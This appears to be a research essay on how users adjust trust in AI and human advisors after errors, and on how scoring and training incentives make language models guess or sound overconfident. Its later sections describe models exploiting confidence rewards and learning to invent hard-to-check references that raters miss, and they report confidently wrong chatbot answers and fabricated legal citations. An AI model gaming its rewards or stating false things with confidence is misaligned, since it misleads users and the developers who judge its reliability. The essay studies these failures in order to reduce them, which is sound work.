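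On the last question, the advisor's arguments were a poor guide to which answers were true, so they did not give participants a good reason to switch despite its record. Across all three kinds of advisor, participants switched to 76% of the true answers and 82% of the false ones, a difference that could be chance. Their accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

In the third experiment, participants began the last question almost certain of their own answer, and 21% followed an unhelpful advisor. That rate is closer to what Bayes' rule requires, and Jones and colleagues could not distinguish it from the rate at which people would change their answer by chance.

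### Why missing feedback excuses some misplaced trust

The results without feedback reflect less badly on users than they seem to. Every advisor, whatever its accuracy, agreed with the participant on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two, so participants could not use agreement to judge accuracy. When the detection rate is zero, users discover no errors, and Bayes' rule gives them no reason to trust a bad advisor less than a good one.

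Participants were partly able to tell true claims from false ones without feedback. In the third experiment's first four conversations without feedback, when the advisor contradicted them, they accepted 81% of its true claims but only 48% of its false ones. Yet they followed the unhelpful advisor on the last question as often as others followed the helpful one. Crichton described a similar mistake, in which a newspaper reader notices errors in a story on a familiar subject and then trusts the foreign news.

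Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. This caution is partly justified, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A disagreement is weak evidence that the advisor is unreliable when the user may well be wrong.

### Human advisors and language models compared

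In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisor 65% of the time. The gap was already present in the first conversation, where 83% of participants switched to GPT-5's answer when it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for the human advisor.

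A record of errors made the language model less persuasive, and the effect was larger than for human advisors. On the last question, the model persuaded 90% of participants if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half of the time. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's larger drop resembles algorithm aversion, but even a model that had been wrong half of the time persuaded slightly more people than a human who had always been right.

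Participants' views about machines are unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers called both kinds of advisor "an advisor", and 53% of the people with a human advisor thought it was an AI. The advisors' messages differed more, with the language model's about four times as long. Human advisors also made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for a true answer, compared with 5% for the language model, so they could seem not to know the subject even when their answer was right.

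Participants may have reacted too strongly to the language model's two errors. Suppose they initially expected it to be 80% accurate, as firmly as if they had already seen ten of its answers. Four right answers would raise the expected accuracy to 86%, and two right and two wrong would lower it to 71%. The feedback had also shown them that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. The model was still more likely to be right than they were, so they should have switched to its answer every time. Only 55% did so, which suggests that they over-reacted to the errors or still had more faith in their own answers than the feedback supported.

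Trust in the language model began high and fell when participants learned of errors. Its success in disagreements was 90% when it had a perfect record, up from 83%, but the difference could be due to chance. The rise was clearer, from 74% to 90%, in a comparison that balanced true and false claims, but Jones and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance. Some asymmetry is to be expected, as with the weather forecaster.

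### What people will pay for a tool that errs

Anthis and colleagues showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. To measure trust, the researchers then had participants offer an amount they would pay to use the tool on new tasks, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

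Participants could use the tool if their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price. They then paid that price rather than their bid, so they had no reason to bid less than using the tool was worth to them. Someone who cares only about average winnings should bid 50 cents times the probability of success they expect, so that probability can be calculated from their bid.

| Failures in ten | Success rate seen | Average bid | Success rate the bid implies | Bid that would match the rate seen |
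|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 27 cents | 54% | 45 cents |
| 3 | 70% | 24 cents | 48% | 35 cents |
| 5 | 50% | 21 cents | 42% | 25 cents |

Participants bid too little for a tool that was right nine times out of ten, but they also reacted weakly to further failures. Between the top and bottom rows, the success rate they saw fell by 40 percentage points, while the rate implied by their bids fell by only 12. The averages fit a Bayesian user whose starting belief was equivalent to having seen about 23 earlier tasks, 39% of them successful.

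That starting belief may be rational. Participants had watched the tool respond to somebody else's prompts and now had to write their own, so they may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool's. Risk-averse people also bid less than the average winnings. Everyone saw at least one failure, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the first one.

Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to do more damage because they are more surprising. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But failures on easy tasks did significantly lower participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be. In earlier research cited in the paper, people also rated a model as less accurate if it erred on tasks described as easy.

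### An error that somebody corrects in time

Kim and colleagues studied an error that did no lasting harm. Their 157 participants played students choosing courses with help from a human academic advisor. In half of the versions, the advisor at first failed to notice that a chosen course was invalid. In some versions, the advisor then found the problem in a rule book. In others, the advisor asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or the assistant monitored the conversation and flagged the problem itself. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

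The error still lowered trust in the advisor considerably. In the condition without an AI assistant, participants rated the advisor's trustworthiness at 84.6 out of 100 when there was no error and 63.9 when there was one. If these ratings were probabilities that the advisor was good, the odds would have been about 5.5:1 without the error and 1.8:1 with it. A Bayesian would report this difference if, for example, good advisors made this kind of error in 10% of sessions and poor ones in 26%. The lower rating could therefore plausibly be a calibrated response to the error, though a trust rating is not a probability and each participant gave only one.

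It is also reasonable to penalise an advisor for an error that somebody corrects, because the correction does not make the advisor more competent. But the correction should change how safe it is to use the advisor again, since an advisor with a reliable checker can serve a student well even if the advisor alone would not.

Kim and colleagues therefore expected the AI's involvement to soften the penalty and to shift some trust to the AI or to the advisor and AI as a team. The results supported neither hypothesis. Participants' willingness to use the advisor again fell by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale without AI, by 1.2 if the advisor had asked the AI for a check, and by 0.6 if the AI monitored the conversation automatically. The order was as expected, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance in this study. Trust in the AI did not rise when it caught the error. Participants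 had little evidence about the AI, which was right whenever it intervened and did not indicate how sure it was.

Errors also made participants' trust ratings vary more. Without AI, the standard deviation was 15 points when there was no error and 23 when there was one. Some people lose far more trust than average, like the respondent in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* who wrote after seeing one example that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

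### When the error comes and how much it costs

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to act as military operators or social media moderators. Each person watched an AI system classify 14 images. The system made no errors for some groups and one error for the others, on the first image, the last or one in between. The error was always a false alarm, and a separate group of people had rated how serious each false alarm was.

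If a classifier's accuracy is fixed, Bayes' rule implies that the timing of an error doesn't affect a user's final confidence in the classifier. Suppose a user is 90% sure that the classifier's error rate is 2% and otherwise believes it is 20%. If the classifier gets the first image wrong and the next 13 right, the user's confidence in the lower rate falls to 47% and then rises to 93%. If the error comes after the 13 correct answers, confidence rises to 99% and then falls to 93%.

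Freel and colleagues found that trust depended on the error's timing and severity as well as the classifier's accuracy. They warn that designers could exploit this by arranging outputs so that a session ends well. In some earlier experiments with robots, late failures damaged trust more than early ones, but in another, severe errors did more damage at the beginning. Giving more weight to a recent error makes sense if the system may have changed, for example because its developer has released a new version, but it makes little sense when users see 14 images in one sitting.

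Users have good reason to demand more accuracy after a harmful error, even if they learn nothing new about the error rate. Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026), in *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*, tested how people respond to invented details in AI travel advice in two experiments with 1,004 and 241 participants. People's intention to follow the advice fell further if the error had bad consequences. That could be a sensible response to the stakes, an exaggerated belief about how often the AI errs, or both.

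A study from August 2026 examined what happens between an error in AI shopping advice and the user's decision to stop using the assistant. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest and two colleagues first interviewed 25 consumers who had encountered such errors. They then gave 590 people in 15 European countries a short scenario in which an AI assistant either recommended a product accurately or made something up. People who read about the invented recommendation scored 4.48 on a measure of how far the assistant had failed their expectations, compared with 2.18 for the others.

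These scores measure surprise, not a fall in trust, so they have no Bayesian counterpart. In the study's statistical model, people who felt let down reported more checking and scepticism, thought the assistant less competent and adjusted their trust more. Those who adjusted their trust more were less willing to use the assistant again or buy the product. Once the model included this adjustment, the wrong answer had no significant direct effect on these intentions. That fits the assumption that errors matter through what users conclude from them. However, the researchers measured all the steps in the same survey, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain.

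Some participants also saw a notice meant to make the system more transparent. It did not significantly reduce their disappointment with a wrong answer.

### Errors made with confidence

Confidence makes an advisor more persuasive at first but can make an error more damaging. In experiments that Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues published in 2007, an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and the less confident witness could then even seem more credible. Kim and colleagues cite a later paper by Tenney and others for the explanation that errors are especially damaging if listeners take them as evidence of poor self-assessment.

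Bayes' rule supports a larger penalty for confident errors because they are stronger evidence of bluffing or poor self-knowledge. Suppose that a well-calibrated advisor is wrong 5% of the time when it claims to be 95% sure and 40% of the time when it claims to be 60% sure. A poorly calibrated advisor is wrong 40% of the time whatever it claims. A user who is 80% sure that the advisor is well calibrated should become only 33% sure after it makes an error while claiming to be 95% sure. If it claimed to be 60% sure, the user should remain 80% sure, because both types of advisor make such errors equally often.

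Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues studied the same question with AI systems in 2023. Participants saw a system's stated confidence in its answers to simple questions, then bet on whether the answers were right. Even a few confidently wrong answers damaged trust, which then recovered very slowly. In the example above, if a poorly calibrated advisor is right 60% of the time, the user would need to see five confident right answers in a row to get back above 80%. Recovery should take longer if the errors were more frequent or the two types were harder to tell apart.

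Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, report that Rechkemmer and Yin found a model's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its predictions. This helps a cautious advisor only if users discover enough errors to compare its record with those of other advisors.

Stated doubt can also stop users from acting on an error. Poelitz and colleagues asked 210 people to judge recorded moves by an AI that was placing puzzle pieces according to a person's instructions. With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones. When the researchers added a precise description of each piece and expressions of doubt on the wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

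Unlike an AI, the researchers knew which moves were wrong. When they used the AI's uncertainty estimates to place the doubts, people deferred to the doubts but did not make better decisions. Hedging can therefore make people less likely to accept right answers as well as wrong ones. The study did not measure whether users who discover an error lose less trust in an AI if it had hedged.

### Whether an explanation restores trust

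An advisor can also explain itself after an error. *When Robots Say No* (2025) repeatedly measured 38 people's trust in a robot during a game in which it broke that trust partway through. By the end, average trust had recovered to 7.89, nearly its earlier level, among people who received an explanation, but only to 6.21 among the others.

If the user can't check an explanation, a Bayesian would give it weight only if a good advisor was more likely than a bad one to offer it. An explanation can also help by showing that the cause was confined to one case, as with the assistant that transposed two digits. The shoppers in the interviews Nordqvist describes generally found apologies and broad explanations less useful than changes that would prevent another false answer.

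### Over-reaction, under-reaction and the limits of short experiments

People sometimes react too little to an advisor's errors and sometimes too much. The clearest under-reaction is in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, where most participants followed an advisor they had just seen fail four times out of four. Assuming participants knew nothing else about the diagram tool, their bids for it also changed too little with its record. The low bids for a tool with one failure in ten, and the effects of an error's timing, suggest too much distrust. But the evidence that people routinely give up on an advisor after a single error is weak, since even the clear penalty in the course-planning study could be calibrated.

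People's initial trust in an advisor varies across the studies at least as much as their response to errors. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for right answers, so participants lost nothing by following the advisor. In the diagram experiment, participants risked their own payment. A user who is about to submit a paper or take a medicine has more to lose than either group, and may also check more.

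In the experiments that measured reactions to real or staged errors, the researchers controlled which errors participants learned about, usually all of them or none. Ordinary users of an AI assistant discover some errors, miss others and do not know what share they catch. These experiments therefore cannot show whether people allow for errors they have missed or assume that an advisor with no known errors has made none.

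Short tasks also leave out the option to stop using the advisor, which makes distrust hard to reverse. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had to hold all five conversations, so even those who had lost faith in the advisor kept receiving evidence about it. Outside the laboratory, people who lose faith in an advisor can leave and never learn whether they were right to do so.

Participants also have no reason to punish the advisor for its mistakes. They will probably never meet it again, and the experimenters determine its answers regardless of how participants respond. If some users stop listening to an advisor to make it more careful, a half-hour experiment will not reveal this.

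## How human advisors and trained language models behave when answers are scored

In other experiments, participants act as advisors, and their pay depends on what users think of them or do with their advice. Developers influence language models in a similar way when they score answers in training and testing, and some scoring methods favour a guess over an honest "I don't know".

### Reporters paid for seeming well informed

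In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) tested Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory, in which analysts hide evidence that might make them look badly informed. In each round, a participant acting as reporter saw the colour of a ball's shell and reported "blue" or "orange" to an evaluator. The state was the colour of the ball's hidden core. Half of the time the ball came from an informative urn, where shell and core always matched. Otherwise it came from an urn where the shell revealed nothing about the core. Neither participant knew which urn the ball came from.

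The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the urn was informative. The reporter received that fraction of a euro. Reporters could call an orange shell blue, but the rules did not allow them to call a blue shell orange.

Suppose evaluators expect honesty. A report that matches the core raises their estimate from 50% to 67%, and a mismatch lowers it to zero. If 60% of cores are blue, an orange shell means a two-thirds chance of an orange core, so the reporter can expect 44 cents for telling the truth and 22 cents for lying. If 80% of cores are blue, the core is probably blue even when the shell is orange, so a lie earns 38 cents on average and the truth 29. Honesty can therefore be an equilibrium when 60% of cores are blue, but when 80% are, the only equilibrium is to report blue every time.

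Experienced reporters chose to be honest 49% of the time when 60% of cores were blue and 37% of the time when 80% were, although theory predicts no honesty in the second case. About 30% of reporters were mostly honest in both conditions, even though honesty cost them about 10 cents per orange shell when blue cores were common. Meloso and colleagues suggest that these people dislike lying.

When 60% of cores were blue, reporters chose to lie about half of the time, even though telling the truth earned slightly more given how evaluators responded. Honesty rose to about 66% when the evaluators were replaced by a computer that accepted every report as true. It did not rise when the computer had to learn from experience how much to trust reporters. People may therefore need to be confident that users will believe them before honesty seems worthwhile.

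The human evaluators punished some errors too heavily. When 80% of cores were blue and a reporter wrongly said blue, they put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average. Given how often reporters actually lied, Bayes' rule implies 44%. This lowered the expected payment for calling an orange shell blue from about 50 cents to 45, but reporters still earned more by lying than the 35 cents they got for an honest report.

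### Restraint towards users

In Ely and Välimäki's model, a good mechanic does needless tune-ups to avoid looking like a bad one. Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, tested the effects of reputation in the laboratory by varying whether a long-run player's partners could see that player's past choices. Reputation seldom did harm, and its benefits were smaller than theory predicted. When players' concern for reputation conflicted with their concern for other people, the concern for others was easily the stronger. A mechanic who cared about customers in this way would replace an engine that needed replacing, whatever later motorists might think, and with enough such mechanics, motorists would keep coming.

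Advisors may also avoid giving bad advice out of self-interest. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) grouped one advisor with the same five investors for 20 rounds. Each investor could keep 7 units of money or invest them in a project of uncertain quality, which paid more if others invested too. The advisor had a noisy estimate of the quality. Except at the lowest quality, the advisor earned 10 if everybody invested and 2 otherwise, even if the investors lost money.

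In a single round, the advisor would do best to recommend investing unless the estimate was at its lowest. Investors would still follow the advice, because it would earn them 7.73 on average. Over 20 rounds, advisors typically didn't recommend projects that were certain to harm investors. This restraint can be an equilibrium in the repeated game, so it doesn't prove that advisors cared about the investors.

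A computer that gave the advice that was best for the advisor in a single round earned no more than human advisors did, because investors who had received bad advice were less likely to follow advice later. Bad advice also hurt advisors when they moved to new groups that knew their history. Cooper and colleagues tried several ways to make advisors more effective, including letting investors check the quality of the advice afterwards. Giving advisors more accurate information helped by far the most.

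### Advisors who change their minds

A user may doubt an advisor who never changes a recommendation, and also one who often does. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) studied this dilemma with 262 participants at Waseda University in Japan. A hidden pot was either blue or red, and three of its five balls had the pot's colour. In each of 10 or 20 periods, an advisor drew three balls, returning each one before the next draw, and then told a guesser that the pot was blue or that it was red. The pot stayed the same throughout, and nobody learned its colour until the end.

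Unbiased advisors earned money when the guesser was right, while biased ones earned it when the guesser chose a particular colour. Guessers knew only the probability that their advisor was unbiased. In theory, a guesser with no other information should follow every recommendation, because an advisor who might be unbiased is better than none. When the advisor was human and possibly biased, guessers followed the recommendation only about 75% of the time.

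Guessers followed advice less often just after it had changed and when the advisor had repeated it many times. If they knew that the advisor was unbiased, changes still had this effect but repetition did not. They trusted computer advisors more than human ones and reacted much less to repetition from them. But when the computer might be biased, a change of advice reduced compliance almost as much as it did with a human.

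Unbiased human advisors changed their recommendation 3.7 times in ten periods, compared with 2.6 for unbiased computers that used all the evidence. The humans probably changed more often because of poor judgement, since 89.5% of their decisions followed the majority of the three latest balls. An advisor who does this is right 65% of the time, compared with 86% by the tenth period for one who counts all thirty balls.

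Kamijo and colleagues show that this habit cannot justify distrusting repeated advice, because a long run of "red" is still evidence for a red pot. But it can justify distrusting a change in advice. Suppose a guesser knows that the advisor is unbiased but looks only at the latest three balls. After hearing "red" three times and then "blue", the guesser should be about 77% sure that the pot is red. Participants who ignored a sudden change may have understood their advisors better than the theory assumes.

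### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers can directly choose how much credit a language model gets for admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests give none. In their first example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

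Such errors begin in *pretraining*, when a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but birthdays do not. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares predicting such patternless facts to predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

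Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while an admission scores zero. Backus and Little similarly find that guessing can benefit an advisor when users check only whether an answer is true, because a wrong guess leaves the advisor no worse off than an admission.

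Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10 but may still score an admission of not knowing below a fairly good answer that contains invented facts. Developers use such scores to choose their data, methods and models, so a test can encourage guessing even if nobody trains a model on it directly.

### How large the penalty should be

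The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If an answer has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs L points, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L), the same threshold as for a user who gains 1 from a right answer and loses L from a wrong one. To make a model answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty should be:

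L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this formula but misprints the result as 2.) A model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2 points.

Suppose a model takes a 100-question test. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions, a 60% chance on each of another 20, and a 10% chance on each of the last 20. The table shows its expected score for three ways of answering.

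| Questions it answers | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 71 | 29 | **71** | 42 | −16 |
| The 80 on which it is at least 60% sure | 69 | 11 | 69 | **58** | 36 |
| The 60 on which it is 95% sure | 57 | 3 | 57 | 54 | **48** |

Without a penalty, the model gains two points by guessing on the hardest questions, at the price of 18 more wrong answers.

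Some school examinations have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty in the question. OpenAI's guidance at the time ranked a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but this ranking does not specify how confident a model should be before it answers. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers readily could score best under a small penalty, and one that often declines to answer could score best under a large one. If the test states the penalty, the same model can adjust to different penalties.

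Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On accuracy, the usual measure, o4-mini did slightly better than GPT-5-mini, although it answered almost everything and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a correct one earned, o4-mini would score below −50 out of 100. When the questions stated how errors would count, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

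The same researchers tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and declined to give a final answer if it judged the two inconsistent. All four models then gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

Even with a penalty of 3, a model will give answers that it rates as 90% likely to be correct but that are right only half the time.

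### Rewards for honest probabilities

Developers can also train a model to state how sure it is. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring stated probabilities that gives the best expected score for honest ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They trained a model by *reinforcement learning*, in which answers that earn higher rewards become more likely. If q is the stated probability, the reward is:

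(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (q − outcome)²

If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as:

p² − (q − p)²

Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that result and its stated probability of being right. Its average score is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 40%, stating 40% earns 0.16 points on average, while claiming 90% loses 0.09.

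This reward is closely related to the penalties above. A test can give 1 for a right answer, t for admitting ignorance and 0 for a wrong answer, which has the same effect on when to answer as subtracting points for errors. If the test draws t at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, its average score is exactly half the sum of 1 and the reward used by Damani and colleagues. Their method therefore prepares a model for every threshold at once, and users can apply whichever one suits their task.

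A proper scoring rule can still reward deliberately wrong answers more than honest ones. The logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors without limit, can do this when it is added to one point for a right answer. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly stated with 50% confidence, then has an expected reward of −0.19, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with zero confidence, gets 0.

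Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open-weight model, on questions whose supporting documents were sometimes missing. The table compares their reward with the usual one, which just gives a point for a right answer. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| | Usual reward | Reward with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the type of question used in training | 63.0% | 62.1% |
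| Calibration error on the same type | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on those sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The first model's calibration error was 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. Prompting that model to think about its uncertainty lowered the error only to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the instruction. The model trained with the Brier score was still too confident on unfamiliar questions. It also always gave an answer, so the experiment measured how honestly it stated its doubts but not how often it would decline to answer.

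Later results have been mixed. *SanSi* (2026) tried a similar reward on a small decision model and found lower calibration error than with ordinary supervised training in all three runs (0.071 compared with 0.100 in one of them), at similar accuracy. But *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models also learned to exploit confidence rewards on practical datasets, so even a theoretically sound reward needs testing.

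### When raters miss errors

All of these methods need a grader who knows the right answer. Developers also train assistants on people's ratings, and a rater who misses an error may reward the answer as if it were right.

Suppose raters give 1 point for an answer that seems right, subtract L for an error they notice and give nothing for "I don't know". If they notice every error, a right answer earns 1 + L more than a wrong one. If they notice only a share γ, this difference shrinks to γ × (1 + L). With a penalty meant to make the model answer only above confidence t, it now pays to answer when:

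p > 1 − (1 − t) / γ

The table shows what happens to a penalty of 3, which should produce a threshold of 75%.

| Errors that raters notice (γ) | Confidence above which answering pays | Penalty needed to restore 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 7 |
| 25% | 0% | 15 |
| 5% | 0% | 79 |

If raters notice a quarter of errors or fewer, the model never gains by admitting ignorance. Raising the penalty would help only if the developer knew γ, which differs from one kind of error to another. Suppose raters notice half of the invented articles attributed to famous journals but only 5% of those attributed to obscure ones. With a penalty of 3, an invented article in a famous journal loses 1 point on average, while one in an obscure journal earns 0.8, almost as much as a real reference. Training on these ratings would teach the model to invent articles in obscure journals, even if nobody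 wanted it to deceive.

Raters may also prefer confidence for its own sake. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones and that training teaches the model this preference, but it relies on earlier work for the claim. Damani and colleagues cite studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. Some of that training rewarded correctness, so missed errors cannot be the only cause of the overconfidence.

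The best counterevidence is that training on human ratings has made models more truthful in some respects. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which it reduced false statements, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Another study, cited by Damani's group, found that the confidence such models stated in words was more accurate than their internal probabilities. These findings are compatible with the opposing evidence if raters recognise a popular myth but not an invented reference. Training would then remove the errors raters recognise and leave, or even encourage, the others.

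The doubts that models express without being asked are a poor guide to their errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 25% of the wrong answers it examined and 11% of the right ones. By Bayes' rule, the absence of a hedge therefore lowers the chance of an error only from about 44% to 40%. When a question left out something the model needed to know, such as whom it was about, only 27 of 471 answers stated what the model had assumed or pointed out that something was missing.

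## Predictions for AI assistants in use, compared with what is observed

Outside the laboratory, most evidence about AI assistants comes from opinion surveys and commercial tests designed to answer other questions. It can still be compared with five predictions from the models.

### Overconfidence where answers are hard to check

If raters reward wrong answers when they miss the errors, training should leave assistants most overconfident on subjects where errors are hard to find. This assumes that the people and tests that score answers during training also miss the errors that users miss. Developers can test code by running it, so assistants should be less overconfident about code than about pensions.

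*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a test by Saturn, a British company that supplies AI software to financial advisers. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about money, five times each. The 17 models still in use passed 43% of the time on average, and 12% of the time on hard questions, which combined several tax rules with exact figures. The models gave wrong answers in the same authoritative tone as right ones.

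An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so many failures were omissions. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers. Saturn's customers compete with chatbots for clients, which gives the company a reason to set a strict standard.

*7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a 2025 BBC study in which more than half of chatbots' answers about the news had significant errors. About one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles differed from the original or did not exist. *AI Agents* (Bersin) discusses a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union that found 45% of answers to be wrong. For code, *Stack Overflow Survey* (ADTmag, 2026) reports that 66% of developers in a 2025 survey had trouble with solutions that were "almost right, but not quite".

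These figures cannot show the subject in which assistants are most overconfident. Saturn and the BBC used different standards, and the developer survey counts people who have encountered errors, not the errors themselves. A proper comparison would require recording how sure the assistants claimed to be and how often they declined to answer.

A comparison within one product is more informative. The Conway Daily Sun's *Two-thirds of workers don't always check what AI tells them* describes a test by the AI company Oumi, for The New York Times, of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Across 4,326 searches, the summaries were accurate 91% of the time with Gemini 3, up from 85% with Gemini 2. But in 56% of them, the cited source did not support the summary, up from 37% a year earlier. At least 47% of the summaries were therefore accurate but not supported by the cited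 source (91 + 56 − 100).

A reader who knows the subject may notice a wrong answer, but even that reader must open the source to notice an irrelevant citation. The answers, which are easier to check, improved between the two tests while the citations got worse, as the theory predicts. But Google may have changed other things in that time, so the figures do not prove that ease of checking made the difference.

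### Trust where errors come to light

If users start with similar expectations, trust should fall most where they discover the most errors. Developers are a useful group to examine because they often discover that code is faulty when they run it.

In surveys by the programming site Stack Overflow, the share of developers who distrust the accuracy of AI tools rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, when about 33% trusted it (The Letter Two, *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises*, 2025). The Decoder reports that distrust was greatest among the most experienced developers, 20% of whom said they highly distrusted AI tools. Experienced developers may notice more errors, but they may also need less help.

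People who use an assistant more also discover more errors, which could explain why trust fell while AI models improved. Suppose a developer takes 100 answers a month from an assistant that gets 20% of them wrong, and discovers half of the errors, or ten a month. A year later, the developer takes 400 answers a month from a better assistant that gets 10% wrong, and still discovers half of the errors, which is now 20 a month. Someone who judges by the number of errors they discover will trust the new assistant less, while someone who divides that number by the number of answers will trust it more.

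The surveys have other weaknesses. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part, so they are not a random sample of developers. The 2025 respondents may also have included more people who had started using AI reluctantly. To test the prediction, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare developers with users who seldom discover the AI's errors.

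Invented citations in court filings also tend to be discovered, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases a brief relies on. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received the reply that it was.

Such fines did not end the practice. By the end of 2025, researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed hundreds of court cases involving invented material. The total could have grown even if sanctions had an effect, because more lawyers were using AI and more judges were looking for invented cases. To know whether sanctions reduced the problem, one would need the share of AI-assisted briefs that contain invented citations, including citations that nobody caught.

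A modest fine might deter few lawyers from filing unchecked briefs. Suppose it takes an hour worth $300 to check the citations in a brief, an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of citing an invented case, and the court discovers 80% of such cases. A $5,000 fine costs a lawyer who doesn't check an average of $200 per brief (5,000 × 0.05 × 0.8), which is less than the cost of checking. The fine alone would make checking worthwhile only if it exceeded $7,500. Lawyers may also lose clients or face professional discipline, which may deter them more than the fine does.

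### Confidence among users who seldom check

If users count every answer as correct unless they learn it is wrong, we would expect them to overrate an assistant's accuracy, and to overrate it more the less they check. The available surveys measure confidence in AI more often than whether that confidence is justified.

Atlassian, a software company, describes a 2025 study in which Microsoft Research asked 319 workers about 936 occasions when they had used AI. The workers who put the least effort into checking had the most confidence in the AI. This fits the prediction, but people could also be checking less because they already trust the assistant. Both could be true, in which case people who trust an assistant too much would be less likely to discover the mistakes that would lower their confidence.

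*Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 US office workers by Charter, a workplace research company. About 33% of executives and 35% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16% of workers who manage nobody. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the survey report, said that AI is very good at executive summaries but less good at the specific problems that other workers more often face. Executives may discover fewer errors because a summary is harder to prove wrong, or because somebody else has to deal with the consequences. The survey measured only stated trust, not whether executives follow AI advice on important decisions.

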